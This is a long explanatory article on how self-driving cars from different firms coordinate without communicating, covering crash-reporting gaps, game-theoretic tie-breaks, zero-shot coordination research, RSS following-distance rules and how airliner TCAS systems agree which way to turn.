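Two AI-driven cars can also collide without either making a decision. On 16 November 2026, a truck hit a Waymo car that was stopped at a traffic light in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* quotes a Waymo statement that the truck was travelling at more than 80 mph on a 35 mph road. The impact pushed the car into the next lane, where it struck a second Waymo car, and it also hit the vehicle behind. One person had life-threatening injuries and two others had less serious ones. Police said speed may have contributed.

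At 80 mph the truck covered about 36 metres every second. It set both the timing and the direction of the impact, so neither Waymo car's best action depended on what the other did. A list of collisions between automated vehicles would include this crash, but we can learn nothing from it about how such vehicles deal with each other. The same is true of a case in Waymo's (2025) data notes, in which a single federal crash report covered two Waymo vehicles, one of them legally parked.

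### Why nobody can count the collisions

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions two more collisions, both minor sideswipes between cars of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, in April and May 2023. That makes seven documented collisions in which both machines were automated. Six were each between two cars of the same firm and the seventh was the one with the delivery robot, so none was between driverless cars of different firms.

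Seven is a minimum. No one can derive the true number, or the number between different firms, from the US federal crash reports. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The form has a field for what the car collided with, but Waymo entered "SUV" for the airport collision and "Other" for the delivery robot. Only the written narratives show that the other machines were automated. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists 2,686 of the federal reports, from 11 manufacturers, by vehicle, place and speed, but has no column for whether the crash partner was automated.

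Matching two firms' reports does not solve the problem. Before June 2025, both firms in a shared crash had to file, so a researcher could in principle look for pairs. NHTSA gives reports an incident number for this purpose, but Teoh and colleagues point out that the number is assigned per company, not per crash. Since the rules changed in June 2025, generally only one firm reports a shared crash.

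Reading every narrative would raise the minimum but not give an exact count. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a narrative confidential, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all were at least partly blacked out, some entirely. The researchers read the narratives of 977 separate incidents up to December 2024 and gave the Cruise sideswipes only as examples, so there may have been others. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), by Wiacek at NHTSA, sorts 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 by type and movement but not by whether the other vehicle was automated. California's Department of Motor Vehicles keeps its own file of collision reports, listed by firm and date, and had received 915 by 9 January 2026.

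The Austin swerve and the October stand-off caused no reported damage or injury, so they fall outside the federal rules. But such encounters are needed to calculate risk, which is the number of collisions divided by the number of encounters. If two firms' cars have met N times without a collision, the risk per encounter is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such encounters, it is below about 3 in 10,000. NHTSA does not require firms to report their miles, fleet sizes or encounters, so nobody outside the firms can work out N.

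### What crash-rate studies measure

The best evidence on driverless cars compares them with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues, who work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

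The study does not separate crashes with automated vehicles from crashes with human drivers, and its methods exclude many of the collisions relevant here. The researchers excluded 88 incidents that happened off public roads, for example in parking garages. The airport collision came after the study period, but the same rule would have excluded it. Of the 736 crashes left after all exclusions, they judged 577 too minor for a police report, probably including the Cruise sideswipes. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other firms do not publish enough mileage data.

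Waymo's own comparison has a similar gap. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but in 2025 it stopped comparing its rate of crashes that caused any property damage with that of human drivers, because NHTSA's new reporting thresholds had made a fair comparison impossible. Its published results now focus on injuries and airbag deployments. The airport and delivery-robot collisions caused no reported injuries, so they do not count towards the injury figures. The truck crash in November 2026 does count, because people were hurt, although neither Waymo car helped cause it.

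These studies still offer some reassurance. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and they will probably rarely run into the back of a Tesla either. This reasoning works when one careful car can prevent a crash alone, for example by keeping its distance in a lane, but it is weaker when the danger arises because the two cars' forecasts conflict. The two cars that hit each other at Phoenix airport, at little more than walking pace, both belonged to Waymo's fleet.

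The number of encounters will also grow faster than the number of miles driven. Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five times its present fleet. If they all worked the same streets, each car would meet five times as many others, so there would be 25 times as many encounters in five times the miles. Expansion into new cities would lower that figure, while robotaxis gathering at depots, airports and busy centres would raise it. A weakness that appears only when two driverless cars meet could therefore barely affect today's crash rate per mile but contribute noticeably to it within a few years.

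## Coordinating without communication

When the Waymo car and the Tesla can only watch each other, each has to act on a forecast of what the other will do. The planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, updates it about ten times a second, so it can correct a bad forecast while there is still room to brake.

*Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem, 2025) models such a planner for roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights. One part searches a library of ready-made manoeuvres for a legal route. Another follows the route and adjusts steering and acceleration to avoid moving vehicles. The cars exchange no information and have no central controller. Many earlier models assumed that all the cars cooperate, which rules out collisions, so those models cannot be used to study how collisions happen.

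### When both forecasts are wrong

The simplest forecast assumes that the other car will carry on as it is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses a forecast of this type, called naive prediction, in which the other car keeps its present acceleration and, if it is braking, stays still once it has stopped.

Suppose the Waymo car and the Tesla are each 20 metres from the point where their paths cross, travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and braking gently at 3 m/s². Each planner forecasts that the other car will stop after 16.7 metres, just short of that point, so both cars release their brakes and go. Both planners then detect that the other car is no longer braking, forecast a collision and brake again. Each now forecasts that the other will stop, and the cycle restarts. If each car takes 0.3 seconds to respond,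 it needs about 10 metres at this speed to respond and brake hard to a stop, which leaves room for about three reversals. If both cars are going when that room runs out, they collide.

Small differences in speed or timing will usually end the cycle sooner. But both forecasts fail because neither includes the other car's response to the forecaster's move. A better planner would include that response, which would require a good model of the other firm's planner.

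*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a self-driving car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed script. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same starting point and destination, the two cars collide.

### Swerving to opposite sides

Two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, one driving north and the other south, and it is too late for both to stop. They will pass safely if one swerves east and the other west, but collide if both swerve east or both swerve west. Two of the four outcomes are therefore safe, and if each car chooses at random, the chance of a collision is one half.

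Game theory narrows the choice but does not determine which way a car should turn. *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Di, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a Nash equilibrium as an outcome in which no car can improve its own result by changing its behaviour alone. Both good outcomes meet that definition.

Two cars meeting head-on can avoid a collision by following a convention, such as each swerving to its own right. The northbound car then goes east and the southbound car goes west. This works well when both cars run identical software, because one instruction sends them in opposite directions. Cars from two firms avoid each other only if both firms chose the same side. Traffic law usually makes that choice for them, but a car that has learned to pass a parked lorry on the left may not keep right in every case. If one firm's cars swerve right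 and the other's swerve left, they will collide every time they meet this way, rather than half the time as they would if each chose at random. Airliners avoid this with a tie-break rule, which is fixed in advance and gives two otherwise identical machines different roles.

### Two cars that both wait

When two cars meet at a crossroads, one must go and the other must wait, and caution alone can't produce that result. Suppose that getting through is worth 1 point to a car, waiting is worth 0 and a crash loses it 1,000. Going is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other car also goes is below about 1 in 1,000. A car can rarely predict another firm's car with that much certainty, so both wait. The three robotaxis that pedestrians filmed facing one another in October 2026 may have been stuck for this reason, although nobody has published the cause.

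Random back-off lets two cars at a junction settle who goes first without exchanging messages. In each round, each car goes with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits. Exactly one car goes half the time, both wait a quarter of the time and both go a quarter of the time. If the cars repeated this until at least one moved and had no way to abort, both would enter the junction in one encounter in three. They therefore have to start slowly and stop as soon as they detect that the other has started too, so that when both go they lose a little time instead of crashing.

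A lower probability of going means fewer aborts but a longer wait:

| Chance that each car goes in a round | Exactly one goes | Both go | Both wait | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 5.6 |

Cars that have already stopped can easily abort a move. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² for half a second moves 25 centimetres and needs another 7 centimetres to stop. The two cars that must swerve at 50 km/h cannot abort, because each needs nearly 14 metres to brake. Random back-off can therefore resolve a stand-off, but emergencies still require a convention.

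The cars also need to agree on what to do after each round. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers and score only when they choose the same one. If their first choices differ, they have to choose at random again, because neither has a reason to be the one who switches. If their first choices match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan always works if both players follow it, but if one repeats and the other switches, they always fail.

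### Why identical software can be worse

Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same situation will both wait or both go in every round. Random choices help only if the two copies draw different random numbers. If both generate them from the same starting value, such as the time on a shared clock, they will draw the same numbers and never get past each other.

Different software can break the tie by accident. Suppose Waymo's cars waited two seconds at a blocked junction before edging forward, and Tesla's waited three. A Waymo car would get through every time it met a Tesla, but two Waymo cars would both edge forward after two seconds and block each other again. On real streets, the cars' positions, arrival times and sensor readings almost always differ a little, but software that ignores these differences can't use them to break the tie.

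A firm can fix the problem within its own fleet with almost any rule. Waymo might let the car farther north go first, and Tesla the car farther east. Cars from the same fleet would then always coordinate. When a Waymo car met a Tesla, the two rules would agree in half of the possible positions. In a quarter of them both cars would go, and in another quarter both would wait. Tossing coins would give the same odds, but here trying again would not help, because the cars would still be in the same positions. Neither firm would find the fault by testing only its own cars.

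### Partners that never trained together

Learned systems can acquire private conventions of this sort without any engineer choosing them. Many learn by self-play, in which a program trains with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when such a program has to cooperate with a partner it has never trained with, which is called zero-shot coordination. The paper's example is self-driving cars from several firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic.

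Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers and score a point only if they choose the same one, so their chance is one in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both should choose it, because it is the only lever that stands out. If both picked at random among the other nine, they would score 0.11 points on average. Programs trained by self-play settled on one of the nine, scored a full point with their training partner and failed with programs trained separately. Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the partners' lever labels during training. A habit such as "always choose the third lever" then stops working, and the programs learn to use only features that a stranger would also notice.

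The effect was just as clear in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and can score up to 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with the same self-play method but different random starting points and network designs. The programs averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, a colour hint that meant "discard your first card" to one program meant "play your second card" to the other. Other-play raised the average score between programs that had not trained together to 15.3, and to 22.1 when combined with an extra training task. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play program, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play one.

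Other-play requires designers to list in advance which features of the situation are interchangeable, and it requires a partner trained with a similar method. Both requirements would be hard to meet on the road. If Waymo used other-play and Tesla did not, there would be little theoretical guarantee that their cars would coordinate.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains the failure more generally. Programs that train together get good at handling the situations they create together. An unfamiliar partner behaves differently, which leads to situations that were rare or absent in training. Two cars could therefore fail to coordinate even if neither had a private convention.

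Most studies measure the problem by comparing a program's average score with its own training partner to its average score with programs from separate training runs. A large gap shows that the program relies on arbitrary conventions. But programs trained by the same method with one team's code are more alike than the programs in two firms' cars. Two recent papers, neither about driving, use harder tests. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs programs from different implementations of the same method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) pairs programs from different training methods.

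Self-play can also work for driving, at least in simulation. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, took a driving program trained on human drivers in Boston and let it practise with copies of itself in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The simulation used Singapore's road map, speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of its drivers. The program completed 42% of its trips before this practice and over 90% after it. Its realism score, which measures how closely its driving resembles that of real Singapore drivers, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

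The training penalised the program for straying from the human driving it had started with, which should discourage private conventions. Two firms that both train on human driving may get some of the same benefit, because their cars would share some human habits. But every car in the training ran the same program with the same rewards, so the result does not show how the program would cope with another firm's car.

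Traffic also has shared labels that Hanabi and the lever game lack. Both cars can determine which way is north and which car is on the right. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests programs built on language models, removes such labels by giving each player its own random numbering of the levers. Otherwise, both players could have chosen a number that stood out. Two firms' cars can use labels that already exist, as long as both firms use the same one.

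### Searching for collisions between self-driving cars

Most simulated tests put one self-driving car among scripted vehicles. Cavaleri and colleagues built EVITA, a tool that puts several self-driving cars on one simulated street and searches for situations they handle badly.

EVITA starts with ten random scenarios, each of which sets the cars' starting positions and destinations and the timing of any traffic lights. It runs each scenario and counts the interactions, which are moments when a car changes its planned path, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign. EVITA favours scenarios with many interactions and with interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios. It also favours scenarios with few cars, so that engineers can understand what went wrong. It combines and alters the best scenarios to make new ones and repeats the process until its time runs out. EVITA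 does not search for collisions directly, because the researchers expected a wide variety of interactions to produce a wide variety of collisions.

The researchers compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool by Huai and colleagues that also simulates several self-driving cars. DoppelTest searches directly for crashes and traffic violations, so it can find the same fault repeatedly. The main city test used Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese firm Baidu, on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California. The street has one junction with traffic lights and one with stop signs, and each scenario had two to five cars. The researchers gave both tools a budget of 24 hours and repeated each experiment ten times. However, the paper's section on speed gives the budget as 12 processor-hours, which matches its figures of 470 to 570 scenarios at 76 to 92 seconds each.

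EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, and DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 distinct types. A collision's type is the combination of the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle, which gives 968 possible types. The cars interacted about as often with both, so more frequent interaction does not explain EVITA's advantage. Most collisions happened at relative speeds of around 10 to 20 km/h, and the typical one was a failed attempt to overtake. EVITA also exposed more speeding and more failures at red lights.

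The researchers ran a second set of tests with FrenetiX, an open-source planner, on five models of real highways and suburban roads. They limited testing on each road to three hours and eight cars. EVITA found more distinct types of collision than DoppelTest on every road, and more collisions in total on all but one.

These figures show that two research-grade systems, each able to drive a simulated street, still collide with copies of themselves in many different ways. They are not accident rates, because EVITA is designed to search for dangerous situations. They also don't describe Waymo or Tesla, whose software the researchers did not test.

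The researchers present their work as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers. But every scenario ran several copies of one system, either all Apollo or all FrenetiX, so they did not test different firms' systems together. Two different systems might break a tie that two copies cannot, or they might behave in incompatible ways.

A proper test would put each firm's software in a simulator with every other firm's. Texas's first counts included five robotaxi firms, which make ten pairs. If each firm had two software versions on the road, there would be 40 pairs of versions from different firms, and every new release would add more. The firms would also have to share software they keep secret, or at least let someone else run it.

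### A shared rule about distance

Another approach is to give every car the same definition of safe behaviour, so that no car has to guess what the others will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed such a definition in their 2017 paper and named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal idea of reasonable care into five rules:

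1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Other drivers give you the right of way, and you may not take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The best-known part is the formula for following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind may still be accelerating during its response time, and after that it brakes with at least a certain force. It will not hit the car in front if the gap is at least

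d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, and ρ the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The car in front brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 9 m/s². The car behind covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 15.8 metres while braking, or 23.0 metres in total. The car in front needs 10.7 metres to stop, so the safe distance is the difference, 12.3 metres.

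Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car on a road with parallel lanes follows these rules, no collisions occur. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. As soon as that happens, the rules require a response, such as braking, that separates the cars or stops them in time. The same reasoning applies to each dangerous moment that follows, so it covers the whole journey. They argue that the proof extends to junctions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the following-distance part with a computer-checked proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody can derive all the consequences of the rules, because the original paper states them in equations of motion and not in formal logic. It offers a logical version.

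*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the assumptions the proof depends on. Its objections are mostly about braking and measurement. Intel, which owns Mobileye, funded the project. The table shows how the safe distance in the example changes when one assumption fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Distance the cars then need |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | – | 12.3 m |
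| The car in front brakes by at most 9 m/s² | Better tyres or brakes allow 10 m/s² | 13.4 m |
| The car in front cannot stop dead | It hits a boulder that falls onto the road | 23.0 m |
| The car behind brakes by at least 7 m/s² | Worn tyres or a wet road allow only 3 m/s² | 33.4 m |
| The car behind responds within 0.5 s | A late computation makes it 1 s | 22.2 m |

The last row follows from the tail latency of on-board computers and is not one of Koopman and colleagues' examples. They raise other problems with the formula. It assumes the cars' speeds and the gap between them are known exactly, but sensors measure them with some error. Hills and bends reduce the grip available for braking. The rule for cars travelling in the same direction assumes that the car in front never moves backwards, which cars on icy hills sometimes do. A third car can also cut in and instantly remove a safe gap.

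Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the cars stop. Suppose the car in front can brake at only 3 m/s² and the car behind at 7. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car behind would stop first. But the car behind starts braking half a second late, and by then it is closing in, so it needs a gap of about 1.4 metres to avoid a collision while both are still moving. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the car in front brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

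Choosing the worst value for every assumption would make the cars safe but impractical. Koopman and colleagues calculated that at 90 km/h the safe following distance is 40.5 metres if both cars have good grip, and 695 metres if the car behind is on ice and the car in front is not. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own limits, and having the car switch between them as the road changes. The formula is then reliable within each category, and the remaining risk is that the car chooses the wrong category.

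Choosing the values that cars assume is a coordination problem when the cars come from different firms. If a Waymo car stays 12.3 metres behind a Tesla because it assumes that no car brakes harder than 9 m/s², and the Tesla brakes at 10 m/s², the Waymo car will hit it at about 14 km/h. Both cars may have followed their own version of the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set the values.

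RSS also does not settle which car goes first. At a junction where one road has priority, the car on the other road must be able to stop before it enters. If neither road has priority, the rules require both cars to brake. This prevents a crash but leaves each car waiting for the other again, so they still need a tie-break.

### Separate agents for separate users

Software agents that book appointments or share a budget have a slower version of the same problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents built on five language models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, it compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The study is relevant here because each agent in the teams served a different person and none was in charge. The agents made no split-second decisions, so the results provide no evidence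 about reaction times.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible result when their agents could message one another and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also did less, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A road full of cautious cars could stall similarly, although the agents may have had different reasons for doing nothing.

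In a simulated clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments in a full calendar, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them for four of the five models. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could send them. The agents could all read the calendar and the patients' notes, so they could coordinate by looking at what the others had done, much as two cars do at a junction. Unlike a calendar entry, which stays in place, another car's move is still under way when a car has to respond to it.

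A shared order of priority also helped in another setting, where four users each wanted a software fix approved before a deadline and there was not enough time to approve all four. Without it, the teams achieved about 80% of the best possible result, compared with just over 90% for the coordinator. When the researchers told every agent the order and appointed a lead agent that dropped the last fix in the queue, the teams reached 97%, in a small number of runs. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents with an added instruction to drop the last fix.

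## How airliners agree which way to turn

Two airliners on a collision course are safe only if they move in opposite directions. Since the early 1990s, their onboard computers have coordinated this by exchanging radio messages about once a second, even when different manufacturers built them. The system, called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), sends one aircraft up and the other down, and never orders a turn to the left or right. Its rules are fixed rather than learned, and a pilot normally carries out its orders.

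The FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces TCAS back to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Manufacturers had working devices by the early 1970s, but these would have raised too many false alarms near busy airports, and they protected an aircraft only from others that carried the same device. TCAS avoids the second problem by using transponders, the radios that answer air traffic control radar, which airliners and many small aircraft already had. After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS II compulsory. By the end of 1993, every airliner with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace.

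### When the computer raises the alarm

The computer queries the transponder of each nearby aircraft, once a second if that aircraft is a possible threat. The reply gives the other aircraft's altitude, and the computer measures that aircraft's distance and rough direction. It calculates the closing speed from successive replies. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time to closest approach. Dividing the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed gives the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

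When both times fall below a first threshold, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". This warns them to look for the other aircraft, but they are not allowed to manoeuvre because of it alone. When both times fall below a second threshold, the computer issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The thresholds depend on altitude.

| Aircraft's altitude | Warning | Order | Vertical gap the order aims for |
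|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 700 ft |

Longer warning times protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alarms, and aircraft fly closer together near airports.

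Time alone is a poor measure when two aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, 25 seconds is only about 260 metres, and a slight turn would bring the aircraft much closer. TCAS therefore also uses fixed limits. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, an aircraft within 0.55 nautical miles (about 1 km) meets the distance test for an order whatever its closing speed, and one within 600 feet vertically meets the altitude test.

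### Up or down, and how strongly

The computer first chooses whether to climb or descend. It projects the other aircraft's present path forward to the closest approach, then calculates where its own aircraft would be after a climb and after a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally selects the direction that gives the larger gap, but if that would take the aircraft through the other's altitude, it selects the opposite direction, as long as this still achieves the gap in the table.

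The computer then chooses the mildest order that achieves the required gap. "Do not climb" may be enough for an aircraft in level flight, while another may need to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The computer keeps recalculating, and can strengthen the order to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it if the other aircraft manoeuvres the wrong way. Once the aircraft are far enough apart, it weakens the order so they stray less from their assigned altitudes.

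### How the two orders stay opposite

If both aircraft have TCAS II, each computer sends the other a message once a second for as long as its order lasts. The message contains a restriction, either "do not pass above" me or "do not pass below" me, rather than a description of the manoeuvre. A computer that has ordered a climb sends "do not pass above", so the other can only choose a downward order, but it calculates how strong that order should be.

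Before choosing a direction, each computer checks whether it has received a restriction. If it has, it complies, with one narrow exception that allows a reversal when the first aircraft's order would take it through the other's altitude. If not, it chooses from the geometry alone. One computer usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so it chooses first and the other follows.

Occasionally both computers detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. Every modern transponder has a 24-bit address that identifies the aircraft, and the computer with the higher address reverses its choice. The address has nothing to do with speed, size or right of way, but both computers have both addresses and apply the same rule, so one exchange is enough, whereas random back-off could need several rounds.

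### One encounter with numbers

Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 8,100 feet and aircraft B at 8,000 feet, head-on, each at 240 knots (444 km/h). They close at 480 knots, or about 250 metres per second. When they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, 40 seconds from meeting, both crews hear the warning. At 3.3 nautical miles, or 25 seconds, A's computer classifies B as a threat, a moment before B's computer classifies A as one. The aircraft are not converging vertically, but their vertical separation is 100 feet, which is within the fixed limit of 600 feet.

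A's computer compares its options. "Do not descend" would leave a gap of 100 feet, less than the required 350. In a climb, the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then 3 to reach 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The aircraft gains about 460 feet before the two meet, so the gap would be 560 feet. A descent would leave A about 360 feet below B, which is also enough, but A would have to pass through B's altitude. A's computer therefore orders a climb and sends B "do not pass above".

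B's computer declares A a threat one second later. It has already received the restriction, so it orders a descent. About 12 seconds after the first order, the aircraft are 350 feet apart with 13 seconds to go, and both computers weaken their orders to "Level off".

Each computer projected the other aircraft's existing path, so either order alone would have been enough. If B's pilot had ignored the order and flown on, A's climb would still have produced a gap of 560 feet. The arrangement would have failed if B's pilot had climbed, because the two aircraft would have risen together and the gap would have stayed at little more than 100 feet.

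The tie-break matters if both aircraft start at nearly the same height. Some transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet, so aircraft at 8,000 and 8,040 feet could report the same figure. If both computers ordered a climb at the same moment, the one with the higher address would change its order to a descent.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

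The two computers had coordinated correctly and issued opposite orders. The controller, who did not know about either order, had given an instruction that was reasonable by itself. Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Combining the two was fatal because the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev did not descend too. A similar near collision had occurred over Japan in 2001, and the FAA notes that in both cases pilots manoeuvred opposite to their TCAS order.

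Before Überlingen, rules and manuals disagreed on whether TCAS or the controller took priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures to make clear that pilots must follow the TCAS order even if it contradicts the controller. The FAA gives the same guidance. Pilots may decline an order if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they are then responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order.

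The guidance also applies to controllers. Once a pilot reports that the aircraft is responding to an order, the controller may not give a contrary instruction. From then until the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude or normal separation is restored, the controller is not responsible for keeping it apart from others. The period in which the pilot follows the machine instead of the controller usually lasts less than a minute.

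### When one side does not comply

Pilots may disobey a rule, so engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0 of TCAS II could reverse a pair of orders, but according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), it could not do so while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. Two aircraft are likely to be that close if one pilot disobeys and both climb or descend together.

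Version 7.1 removes the 100-foot restriction and checks whether the pilot is complying. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) requires new equipment to monitor its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the aircraft is moving against the order, the computer must base its prediction on the actual movement instead of assuming compliance. Suppose B is ordered to climb but its pilot descends, while A's pilot descends as ordered. The prediction now shows a collision, so the computers reverse both orders. A's pilot hears "Climb, climb NOW", and B's order changes to a descent, which its pilot is already flying.

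In TCAS, only the aircraft with the lower address may start this kind of reversal, and the other reverses when it receives the new restriction. ICAO allows at most one such reversal per threat in an encounter, so the two computers cannot keep reversing their decisions as two cars' planners can.

The other main change was to the wording of one order. Under version 7.0, pilots who needed to reduce their rate of climb or descent heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Some increased it instead. AeroSafety World reports that nearly two-thirds of all TCAS orders in European airspace were of this type. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which is sometimes a stronger order than necessary but is hard to misunderstand. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that the risk from aircraft with version 7.0 equalled one mid-air collision in Europe every three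 years, and that a quick upgrade would cut it to a quarter of that level.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the new version on about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) explains that the simulation timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to create the worst situations for TCAS. The results therefore show where the logic fails, not how often aircraft come close in real traffic. The table counts encounters in which the two versions gave different results. In a near collision, the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically.

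| Encounter | Near collisions that version 7.1 prevented | Near collisions that version 7.1 introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot ignores the order | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

The new logic gave slightly worse results when both pilots obeyed. In most of the 23 cases, TCAS ordered an aircraft with a very high vertical speed, such as a climb of 5,000 feet per minute, to go the other way. The aircraft took so long to change direction that the software wrongly detected a disobeying pilot and issued an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski judged this acceptable because 21 of the 23 cases also required a combination of equipment that she expected to be rare. An earlier draft included another change to prevent inappropriate reversals that engineers had observed only in simulation. The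 designers withdrew it because it worsened the results when both pilots obeyed.

These corrections took years. The near collision over Japan was in 2001, the standard for version 7.1 came out in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units in operation by 2010 or 2011. A US regional airliner that crashed in January 2025 still had version 7.0.

### A table of costs computed in advance

Chludzinski also found that changing the TCAS rules to fix one type of encounter often makes another worse. ACAS X, the intended successor, replaces many of those hand-written rules with a table of penalties. Engineers assign a penalty to each undesirable result, such as a near collision, an unnecessary order or a reversal. A computer on the ground then works backwards from the closest approach. It calculates the expected penalty for each possible order with one second left, uses those results to do the same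 for two seconds left, and so on. The finished table covers combinations of altitude difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, time left and the order already in force.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 points for issuing an order. If the chance of a near collision without an order is 1 in 10,000, the average penalty without an order is 1 point, so the system doesn't issue one. If that chance is 1 in 100, the average penalty without an order is 100 points. An order that reduces the chance to 1 in 2,000 has an average penalty of 15 points, 10 for the order and 5 for the remaining risk, so the system issues it.

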